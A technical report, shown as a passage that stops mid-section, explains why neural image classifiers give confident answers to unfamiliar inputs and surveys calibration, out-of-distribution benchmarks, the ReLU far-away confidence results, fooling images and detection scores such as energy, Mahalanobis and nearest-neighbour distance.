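# Fixed categories and the cases they fail to capture: neural classifiers, human perception and AI regulation

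## Fixed sets of categories and inputs that fit none of them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. Phone software uses classifiers to sort photographs, hospitals use them to read scans, and manufacturers use them to find defective parts. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, programs with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets using labelled examples. Most are also *closed-set*, meaning that the developer fixes the list of classes before training and the network must assign every input to one of them.

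Some inputs fit none of a classifier's categories. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a selfie uploaded to a food classifier. The categories are all dishes, so the classifier will label the selfie as a dish unless the developer has built in a way to reject such pictures.

The design relies on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, which is that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. This means they are the same kinds of thing, in the same proportions, recorded in the same way. Benchmark tests usually satisfy this assumption because researchers split one dataset into training and test sets. Real use often violates it. Bosco (2026), in *Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, mentions new types of defect on a production line and sensors whose readings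 drift.

### From an input to a class

A network that classifies photographs as cat or dog receives each photograph as a grid of numbers. The larger part of the network, the encoder, turns that grid into a shorter list of numbers called features, which summarise whatever in the picture proved useful during training. The last layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds a constant for each class, producing one raw score per class, called a *logit*. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) write this calculation as *Wh* + *b* in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, where *h* is the features, *W* the weights and *b* the constants.

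Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called *softmax* turns them into positive numbers that sum to one by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The classifier outputs the class with the largest softmax probability, and that probability is its *confidence*.

Suppose a network that classifies images as cat or dog receives a photograph of a dog and produces a logit of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. Softmax takes the exponentials, about 2.7 and 54.6, and divides each by their total, 57.3, which gives probabilities of about 0.05 for cat and 0.95 for dog. If the same network receives a photograph of an aeroplane, both probabilities should be low, but softmax makes them sum to one, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or higher.

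An image that fits both classes poorly doesn't have to get probabilities near 0.5. Suppose the aeroplane produces logits of −5 for cat and −2 for dog, far below anything a real dog produces. The probabilities are again 0.05 and 0.95, because softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is still 3. The low logits were some indication that the picture was odd, but the division in softmax removed it.

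In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this partly to the exponential function in softmax, which magnifies small differences between logits. A developer could add a "none of these" class, but would then need training pictures of everything else in the world. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) raises this objection, noting that the number of such examples is potentially infinite.

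### Confidence, calibration and familiarity

A network computes a confidence for each input. Its *calibration* is how closely those confidences match its accuracy across a batch of predictions whose correct answers are known. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the network is well calibrated, about 80 of them are right. Perfect calibration means that confidence matches accuracy in this way at every level. To measure how far a network falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. The result is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

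Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence on a 100-class photograph benchmark was well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched for a small five-layer network of an older design. They favoured a correction called temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number that the developer picks using labelled examples held out from training. With a temperature of 2, the dog's logit gap of 3 shrinks to 1.5 and its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.82, as does the aeroplane's. The correction can bring confidence closer to accuracy for dogs in general, but it makes this dog and this aeroplane no easier to tell apart.

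*Familiarity* is how closely an input resembles the training data, and softmax has no term for it. Bosco distinguishes the questions "which known class wins?" and "is this input familiar?", and the largest softmax probability bears only on the first. Confidence can therefore be low for a familiar input and high for an unfamiliar one. A dog half hidden under a blanket may get 0.6 although the network trained on thousands of dogs, while an unfamiliar aeroplane may get 0.95. Statisticians call the doubt about the hidden dog *aleatoric* uncertainty because it comes from the picture itself. The network's lack of knowledge about aeroplanes is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more or better training data could reduce.

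Published work does not always separate calibration from low confidence on inputs from new classes. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts such low confidence as part of being "well-calibrated". Yang and colleagues apply the term only to familiar data, which is more useful because a network can have one property without the other. A well-calibrated network can even be useless, since, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*, a model passes the calibration test if it returns the base rate for every input. On a test set of half cats and half dogs, such a model would always return 0.5.

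A classifier's good calibration on cats and dogs guarantees nothing about how confident it will be about aeroplanes. Two networks could give identical outputs for every cat and dog, while for aeroplanes one returns a confidence of 0.5 and the other 0.99. Their calibration errors would be equal, because the calculation includes only cats and dogs. Adding aeroplanes to the test would not help much because, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, such an input has no correct label among the classes, so every answer is wrong and any confidence is too high. They therefore looked only at the networks' confidence. Most of the methods they tried on a digit classifier gave high confidence to images from a dataset of printed letters.

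In a milder case, the input looks strange but still belongs to a class on the list, so experiments can check the classifier's answer. Ovadia and colleagues distorted photographs in 80 ways and found that, with temperature scaling, calibration error stayed low under slight distortion but rose steeply as the distortion grew. Lehmann and colleagues found the same pattern with 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and calibration error was below 0.04 for the main groups of encoders. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, accuracy fell to 0.34 while confidence stayed too high. The calibration error of the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images reached 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not reduce it (0.403). The 16 encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under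 cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer model families stayed better calibrated under distortion than older ones, and offers reasonable hope that good calibration on familiar data carries over to unforeseen data. But in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that the recent models they tested were underconfident on ordinary photographs. Their calibration error fell as the images became more distorted, because accuracy dropped towards the models' low confidence. Temperature scaling corrected the underconfidence on ordinary photographs, but for one model under severe distortion it made calibration worse. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz,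 Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, some involving medical scans, and often found a trade-off between calibration on shifted data and calibration on familiar data. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated on both.

Calibration sometimes carries over to unusual-looking members of known classes, depending on the model and on how the inputs have changed. A developer cannot tell from the familiar data whether it will. None of these calibration results applies to inputs that belong to none of the classes.

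### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, when its source or kind differs from that of the training data. An input of the kind the model trained on is *in-distribution*, or ID. The distribution can change in two ways. Under *covariate shift*, the appearance of the inputs changes but the classes stay the same, as when the cat-or-dog network receives a pencil sketch of a cat. Under *semantic shift*, an input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as the aeroplane.

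A good system should still answer "cat" to the sketch but decline to answer for the aeroplane. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detection methods, describes this ideal as robustness to covariate shift and detection of semantic shift. Most work on OOD detection concentrates on semantic shift, though researchers disagree about whether the sketch should count as OOD too. Yang and colleagues accept that in some high-risk uses, such as medical imaging, a system might be right to reject anything that differs from its training data.

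Semantic shift comes in degrees. A fox is *near-OOD* for the cat-or-dog network because it shares fur, ears and a muzzle with both classes, while an aeroplane is *far-OOD*. One standard benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as the familiar data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating similar photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD.

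There is no agreed way to separate near from far inputs, however. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has such varied classes that *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits inputs by how hard they are to detect, not by strict similarity of meaning. Under that split, near-OOD inputs are harder to detect by definition. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measure distances between datasets with a separate image-and-text model and sort them into near, mid and far. By that measure, the house numbers are mid-distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, so whether images count as far depends on the dataset they are compared with.

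Several terms overlap with OOD. An *anomaly* is a departure from a defined normal state, and detecting one requires no list of classes. A camera over a bottling line, for example, might be used only to detect cracked bottles, with all sound bottles counting as one group. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that work on anomalies often starts from unfiltered training data that may already contain a few. *Open-set recognition* requires a classifier to sort the classes it knows and reject the rest, which is nearly the same task as OOD detection. The two differ mostly in how researchers build the test. For open-set recognition they hold back some classes of one dataset, perhaps training on cars, dogs, cats, aeroplanes and buses and testing on the other classes too, while for OOD detection they usually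 bring in a second dataset. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, already describes the gap between the two as shrinking.

An *adversarial* input is one altered on purpose to make the classifier fail, typically by changes too faint for a person to notice. For example, the classifier may label a picture "dog" when it still shows a cat. Yang and colleagues class adversarial inputs under covariate shift because the right answer is still on the list. In the aeroplane example, nobody has altered the input, and the list contains no right answer.

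### Scores, thresholds and error rates

To catch unfamiliar inputs, a developer computes a *detection score* for every input and compares it with a threshold. The system accepts inputs at or above the threshold as familiar and rejects the rest. The simplest score is the network's confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Here are ten invented pictures with the confidence the cat-or-dog network might give each.

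| Familiar picture | Score | Unfamiliar picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 0.99 | Aeroplane | 0.95 |
| Dog on a beach | 0.97 | Fox | 0.80 |
| Cat in a garden | 0.92 | Teapot | 0.70 |
| Dog in snow | 0.85 | Wolf | 0.55 |
| Dog under a blanket | 0.60 | Page of text | 0.52 |

A threshold of 0.75 accepts four of the five familiar pictures, but also the aeroplane and the fox. Raising it to 0.90 rejects the fox, but also the dog in snow. No threshold separates the two columns, and which error matters more depends on what the classifier is used for.

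*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. For example, five familiar and five unfamiliar pictures make 25 pairs. The cat on the sofa and the dog on the beach each score as more familiar than all five unfamiliar pictures, the cat in the garden and the dog in snow each score as more familiar than four, and the dog under the blanket scores as more familiar than two. The familiar picture scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

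*FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95%, uses a single threshold instead. The developer sets this threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which requires no unfamiliar examples, and then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. A lower share is better. With only five familiar pictures, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold drops to 0.60. The aeroplane, the fox and the teapot are also accepted, so FPR95 is 60%.

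A few hard familiar inputs can largely determine FPR95. If the dog under the blanket had scored 0.82, FPR95 would have fallen from 60% to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only from 0.80 to 0.88.

Both measures depend on how the scores compare, not on how high they are. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91% but still reached an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored higher. Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% will reject eight of them, along with about 500 ordinary inputs.

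People also approach new things with categories they already have, and legislators write lists of categories before they have seen every case the lists will have to cover. For this reason, the report later covers human perception and then AI law.

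## Why a classifier can be confident about an input unlike its training data

Softmax turns the gap between logits into confidence, so the cat-or-dog network is confident about an aeroplane whenever the aeroplane's two logits are far apart. Researchers have given two explanations for such gaps. The first is geometric and has been proved: in a common type of network, the gap grows without limit as inputs move away from the training data. However, this applies to few real photographs. The second is that training produces features that separate the listed classes, and an unfamiliar object may happen to have some of them. The evidence for this is experimental, but shared features probably cause more of the errors on ordinary pictures.

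### Inputs far from the training data

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The other steps in such a network mostly multiply and add. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and positive, each logit is therefore an *affine* function of the pixel values, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The ReLUs divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constants, so the whole network is *piecewise affine*.

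In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that when all the values of almost any input are multiplied by the same growing factor, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a linear region of the network. If they did, their logits would differ only by a constant there, and the gap between them could never grow. Hein and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a normally trained network would break this condition. The theorem also excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly for the lead, but a random input has zero probability of lying in one.

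The proof starts from the fact that multiplying the input by larger and larger factors moves it outwards along a straight ray. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. In that region, each logit is a fixed slope times the factor, plus a constant. The class with the largest slope eventually has the largest logit, and its lead over every other class grows linearly with the factor.

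Suppose that far along a ray the dog logit is 2*a* and the cat logit is *a*, where *a* is the factor scaling the input. The logits differ by *a*, so the confidence in "dog" is 1/(1 + *e*^−*a*). It rises from 0.73 at *a* = 1 to 0.993 at *a* = 5 and 0.99995 at *a* = 10, although the input has not become any more like a dog.

Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence as *a* grows. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the logits, so the confidence reaches 0.99995 at *a* = 20 instead of 10. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help, because the confidence here is high. A radial basis function network avoids this problem. It computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples, and Hein and colleagues also proved that it gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. They called finding a similar guarantee for neural networks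 an important open problem.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. If black is 0 and white is 1, multiplying a photograph's pixel values by 10 pushes any value above 0.1 past the maximum. An ordinary photograph of an aeroplane has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a dog, so in this sense the two aren't far apart.

Scaling an input can also produce confident answers within the valid range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, and at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received confidence above 95%.

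The theorem does not apply to some newer designs. *Layer normalisation*, a standard step in transformers, rescales a layer's values for each input to a fixed average and spread. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the logits then stay bounded, so confidence cannot approach 1 in the limit. Batch normalisation, an older step that uses averages from the training data, does not keep the logits bounded.

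Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation bounds the average output of infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers. When they trained small networks on simple curves, predictions beyond the training data levelled off with layer normalisation but continued in a straight line without it. On proteins larger than any in training, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in a structural property, compared with 31% for networks without it.

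These experiments measured the size of predictions, not a classifier's confidence, which can be high even when the logits are bounded. If the bound allows two logits to differ by 10, the confidence can still be 0.99995.

### Training against far-away confidence

Hein and colleagues tried to correct the problem during training. Their simpler method fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the classifier for any confidence on them above an even split between classes. The stronger method searches near each noise image for the version on which the classifier is most confident, and trains on that version. The table gives average confidence for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so an even split is 0.1.

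| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from 100 other classes | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

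Both methods removed the confidence on plain noise and lowered it on house numbers, without reducing accuracy. Neither made much difference to confidence on unfamiliar photographs. The theorem still held for the retrained networks. With the stronger method, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Outlier exposure, a related method covered in the next section, replaces the noise with real images of other things.

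Rashid and colleagues instead changed the network's last layer by adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. They computed its logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. Far along a ray, the features and the ordinary logits grow in proportion to *a*, but the new logit grows in proportion to *a*². In the earlier example, suppose the new logit is *a*²/2. At *a* = 1, the logits for "dog", "cat" and "unfamiliar" are 2, 1 and 0.5, and "dog" is the most probable class at 0.63. At *a* = 10, they are 20, 10 and 50, and "unfamiliar" has nearly all the probability. Rashid and colleagues proved that with this class, confidence in the original classes can never approach 1 along a ray. For ReLU networks, they proved that the new class eventually becomes the most probable along almost every ray.

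Their experiments also tested inputs far from the training data separately from valid but unfamiliar images. For noise multiplied by 10,000, FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones) was at least 99.4% for ordinary networks on all five training datasets and 0% with the squared class. On six sets of valid but unfamiliar images, FPR95 for CIFAR-10 classifiers fell from 51.1% to 6.0%.

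However, an extra class without the squaring did just as well on the valid images, at 5.7%. Both versions used the same 300,000 outlier images in training, which probably account for most of the improvement on the valid images. A third method, which estimates how densely the training data fill the feature space, also got 0% on the scaled noise but 38.0% on the valid images. Fixing a classifier's behaviour far from its training data therefore does little for the images users are likely to submit.

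### Features shared with familiar classes

A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that help it do so, such as the shape of a muzzle or an ear. If a fox's muzzle is long enough, these features may have much the same values as they do for a dog, leaving the last layer little information to distinguish the fox from a dog.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, developed this idea to explain why the largest logit often works as a detection score. They proposed that new objects usually get low logits because they lack familiar features, rather than because the network detects anything new in the picture. In a network trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes, pictures from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for pictures from the other four classes.

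Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, trains and boats. They blurred the object in each picture, left the background sharp and recorded which features changed. Features that weakened must have depended on the object. They then looked at 857 pictures of seven new kinds of object, such as cats and buses. For the picture with the lowest top logit, the features together contributed about 7.5 less to that logit than they did on average for familiar pictures. About 6.2 of that shortfall came from features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise its logit.

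For the new pictures with the highest logits, however, object features contributed more than they did for the average familiar picture. This is direct evidence that the unfamiliar pictures hardest to detect are those with familiar features.

The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will make it look unfamiliar, as with the dog under a blanket. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing. In another experiment, training on 80 additional classes raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, presumably because the network learned a wider range of features. They also expect the largest logit to fail when a picture contains both a familiar and a new object. A dog next to an unknown animal will activate all the usual dog features, and the classifier will label the picture "dog" as confidently as if the dog were alone.

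*COSTARR* (2025) suggests that new features have so little effect because weights near zero in the last layer suppress them. For example, the encoder of a classifier trained on cats and dogs may have a feature that responds to wings. Wings do not help to separate cats from dogs, so the feature's weights for both classes may be close to zero. If so, the logits will barely change when an aeroplane activates the feature. On this account, some of the evidence that an input is new is present in the features but lost before softmax. The more a new category resembles the trained ones, the less of this evidence the features contain. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones.

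### Images that fool networks

An object can share a few features with a class without resembling it as a whole. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce extreme examples of this. In each generation, the algorithm changes images at random and keeps a changed image if it raises the network's confidence in some class. When they ran it on a classifier of handwritten digits, every run produced, within 50 generations, images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence but that people could not recognise as digits.

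AlexNet, an early design trained on 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed individual pixels, median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. When it evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained a recognizable feature of the class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network added up local details and made little use of the overall shape.

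Some of the images also fooled other networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For about 64% of the images evolved on one network, the other gave the same label, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. The networks must have learned some of the same features. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained networks with the fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, this cut the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. For digit classifiers, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

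Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be much larger than the part that real pictures of starfish occupy. Such regions exist within the valid range of pixel values, where the ReLU theorem doesn't apply. But the experiments used an algorithm to search for confident mistakes, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur by chance, and the networks tested are more than a decade old.

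A random search gives some idea of what confident mistakes look like when nobody designs the inputs to cause them. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trained a network on small black-and-white images of digits and then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy, but all had digit-like features.

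### Drift towards a constant prediction

If unfamiliar inputs usually lack familiar features, confidence should usually fall as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that it often does. They compared networks' predictions with the best single prediction to use for every input. For a classifier, this is each class's share of the training data, which is 0.5 each for a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs.

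Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on altered inputs such as noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by new customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the constant. The pattern also held for networks that predict a number with a margin of uncertainty. Their margins widened, so the drift toward the constant was not just a general shrinking of the outputs.

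A trained layer responds strongly to a limited set of patterns, and unfamiliar inputs match them less well. Their features shrink from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds largely determine the output. In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, those constants alone produced an output close to the best single prediction to give for every input. If a distorted picture of a dog activates the usual features at half strength, and the constants favour neither class, this has the same effect as a temperature of 2, and a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.82. At a tenth of the strength, the confidence is 0.57.

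This is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. Multiplying every pixel by a large factor makes the features grow, while changing what the picture shows, within the normal range of brightness, usually makes them shrink. Pearce and colleagues argue that diagrams with only two input dimensions have misled researchers on this point, because the most obvious way to create an unusual input there is to enlarge the values, which is hardly possible in photographs.

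Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger features than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from the constant. So did speckled noise on photographs of faces, in a network that estimated age. The network gave older estimates for noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues suspected that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If they are right, the noisy faces shared a feature with wrinkled ones that the network had learned to use.

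Kang and colleagues studied familiar classes in altered form, so their results do not directly cover objects from new classes. This limitation matters most for the aeroplane. The table above suggests that the drift also occurs with new classes but is far from complete. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 0.95 on familiar photographs and between 0.74 and 0.80 on house numbers and unfamiliar photographs, whereas a complete drift would have lowered it to 0.1. Some individual pictures must have had confidence above these averages.

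An ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer, even if its predictions drift all the way to a constant. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Each class is right for a tenth of the pictures, so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions drifted towards those values and the system abstained more often, although its training included no noisy pictures.

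Pearce and colleagues compared the two causes of error on benchmarks that treat one dataset as familiar and others as unfamiliar. They attributed an average loss of 7.4 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and 4.2 points to a combination of growing logits and ambiguous familiar pictures. This suggests that overlapping features were the larger problem, although the split depends on how well their density estimate fitted the features. Both losses nearly disappeared for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but those networks had an easier test because the datasets were as different as satellite images, pets and bean leaves.

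## Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the last layer may discard features that would have marked an input as new. Many detection methods try to recover some of this information by computing a score from a trained classifier's logits or the features before them, without retraining the classifier. Other methods change the training, compare several networks or add a second model. Nearly all detection methods produce a single number for each input. Below, a higher number means a more familiar input, so scores based on distance have a minus sign.

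### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability to find both unfamiliar inputs and familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A low value can mean either, so if a classifier has a category for dogs but not wolves, the score cannot separate a wolf from a half-hidden dog.

The *maximum logit* score is the largest logit, without softmax applied. The *energy* score uses all the logits, raising *e* to the power of each one, adding up the results and taking the logarithm of the sum. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrowed the idea from physics, where a lower energy marks a more probable state. Their energy is the negative of this logarithm, so they reverse the sign to get a detection score. The table compares the three scores for a network with three classes.

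| Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 3, −7, −7 | 0.9999 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |

The logits 10, 0, 0 and 3, −7, −7 have the same gaps and so give the same confidence, but each of the other two scores is 7 higher for the first set. Similarly, the dog and the aeroplane have identical confidence in the cat-or-dog network, but their energy scores are 4.05 and −1.95. Confidence can also be low for a familiar picture of a dog, which might produce the logits 10, 10, 0 if the network has two similar breeds among its classes. Confidence then drops to 0.50, while the other two scores stay high.

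Liu and colleagues showed that the logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the evidence that an input is familiar. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Using the energy score instead of confidence cut average FPR95 from 51% to 33% across six unfamiliar datasets, but AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on pictures of textures.

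The energy score relies on familiar inputs having high logits, which is a usual side effect of training. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the logit of the correct class more than it lowers the others, which raises the energy score of the training data. But the loss doesn't require familiar inputs to have high logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves softmax, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

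The maximum logit is most useful when there are many similar classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that it barely improved on confidence for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.902 against 0.901). For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. The maximum logit also works for networks without softmax that can assign several labels to one photograph. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum with a few of the next-largest logits, choosing how many for each model. It reports an FPR95 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone.

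Logit scores detect noise well but often miss ordinary photographs of things close to the known classes. With an ImageNet classifier, the maximum logit accepted no images of Gaussian noise as familiar. A scene classifier accepted 89% of pictures from 69 kinds of scene outside its known classes.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduces ODIN, which scores each input by its highest softmax probability after dividing the logits by a large temperature. With more than two classes, this division changes the ranking of inputs, because the score then depends on the top logit's average lead over all the others rather than mainly on its lead over the second-highest. ODIN also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which usually raises the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

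### Distances between features

A common network for CIFAR-10 reduces 512 features to ten logits, so two inputs with similar logits can have quite different features. Distance methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

To use the *Mahalanobis distance*, a developer runs the training set through the network and computes the average features of each class, *μ*. The developer also computes one covariance matrix, *Σ*, for all classes together. It records how much each feature varies around its class average, and which features vary together. For an input with features *h*, the squared distance to a class is

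(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

and the detection score is minus the distance to the nearest class. The inverse matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose there are two unrelated features, one with a variance of 4 and the other with a variance of 0.25. An input that is 2 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. If it is 2 units off on the second feature instead, the squared distance is 4/0.25 = 16.

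The method assumes that each class's features follow a multidimensional bell curve, with the same shape for every class. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that this holds for some networks and fails badly for others. On one set of unfamiliar images, FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted) was 31.3% for one transformer and 58.2% for another that classified familiar images slightly better. In the worse network, the overall size of the features varied far more than it would under a bell curve, both within classes and between them. Inputs with small features had small distances whether they were familiar or not. This explains why the method often accepts plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network so weakly that all their features are small.

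One way to improve detection based on Mahalanobis distance is to divide each input's features by their overall length before computing averages, covariance and distances, so that only the direction of the features matters. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. An older variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more bell curve to all the training data regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to its centre from the distance to the nearest class. It is meant for near-OOD inputs, where deviations unrelated to the classes can outweigh the relevant ones.

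*Nearest-neighbour* detection makes no assumption about the shape of the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale the features of every training image to length 1 and store them. They scale a new input's features the same way, and its score is the negative of its distance to the *k*-th closest stored image. They chose *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. With *k* = 1, a single odd training image could make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

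In Sun and colleagues' results, the two methods differed widely on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house numbers and 84% of scenery, while nearest neighbours accepted 28% and 48%. The nearest-neighbour method's average FPR95 fell from 29% to 11% when the network was retrained with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of pictures in the same class and pushes other classes away. The method still accepted 39% of photographs from CIFAR-100. Neither distance can detect a new object if the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a known one, as it may do with a fox and a dog.

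Nearest-neighbour detection also requires the developer to keep features for the whole training set. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each class into clusters and records only the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. One version of its score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside these limits, using the cluster of the predicted class that gives the lowest count. The limits take up little space and are easy to update, but the count misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

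### Averaging over words

Distance methods also apply to language models, but these models compute a separate list of features for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual approach averages these lists over the text and then computes a Mahalanobis distance.

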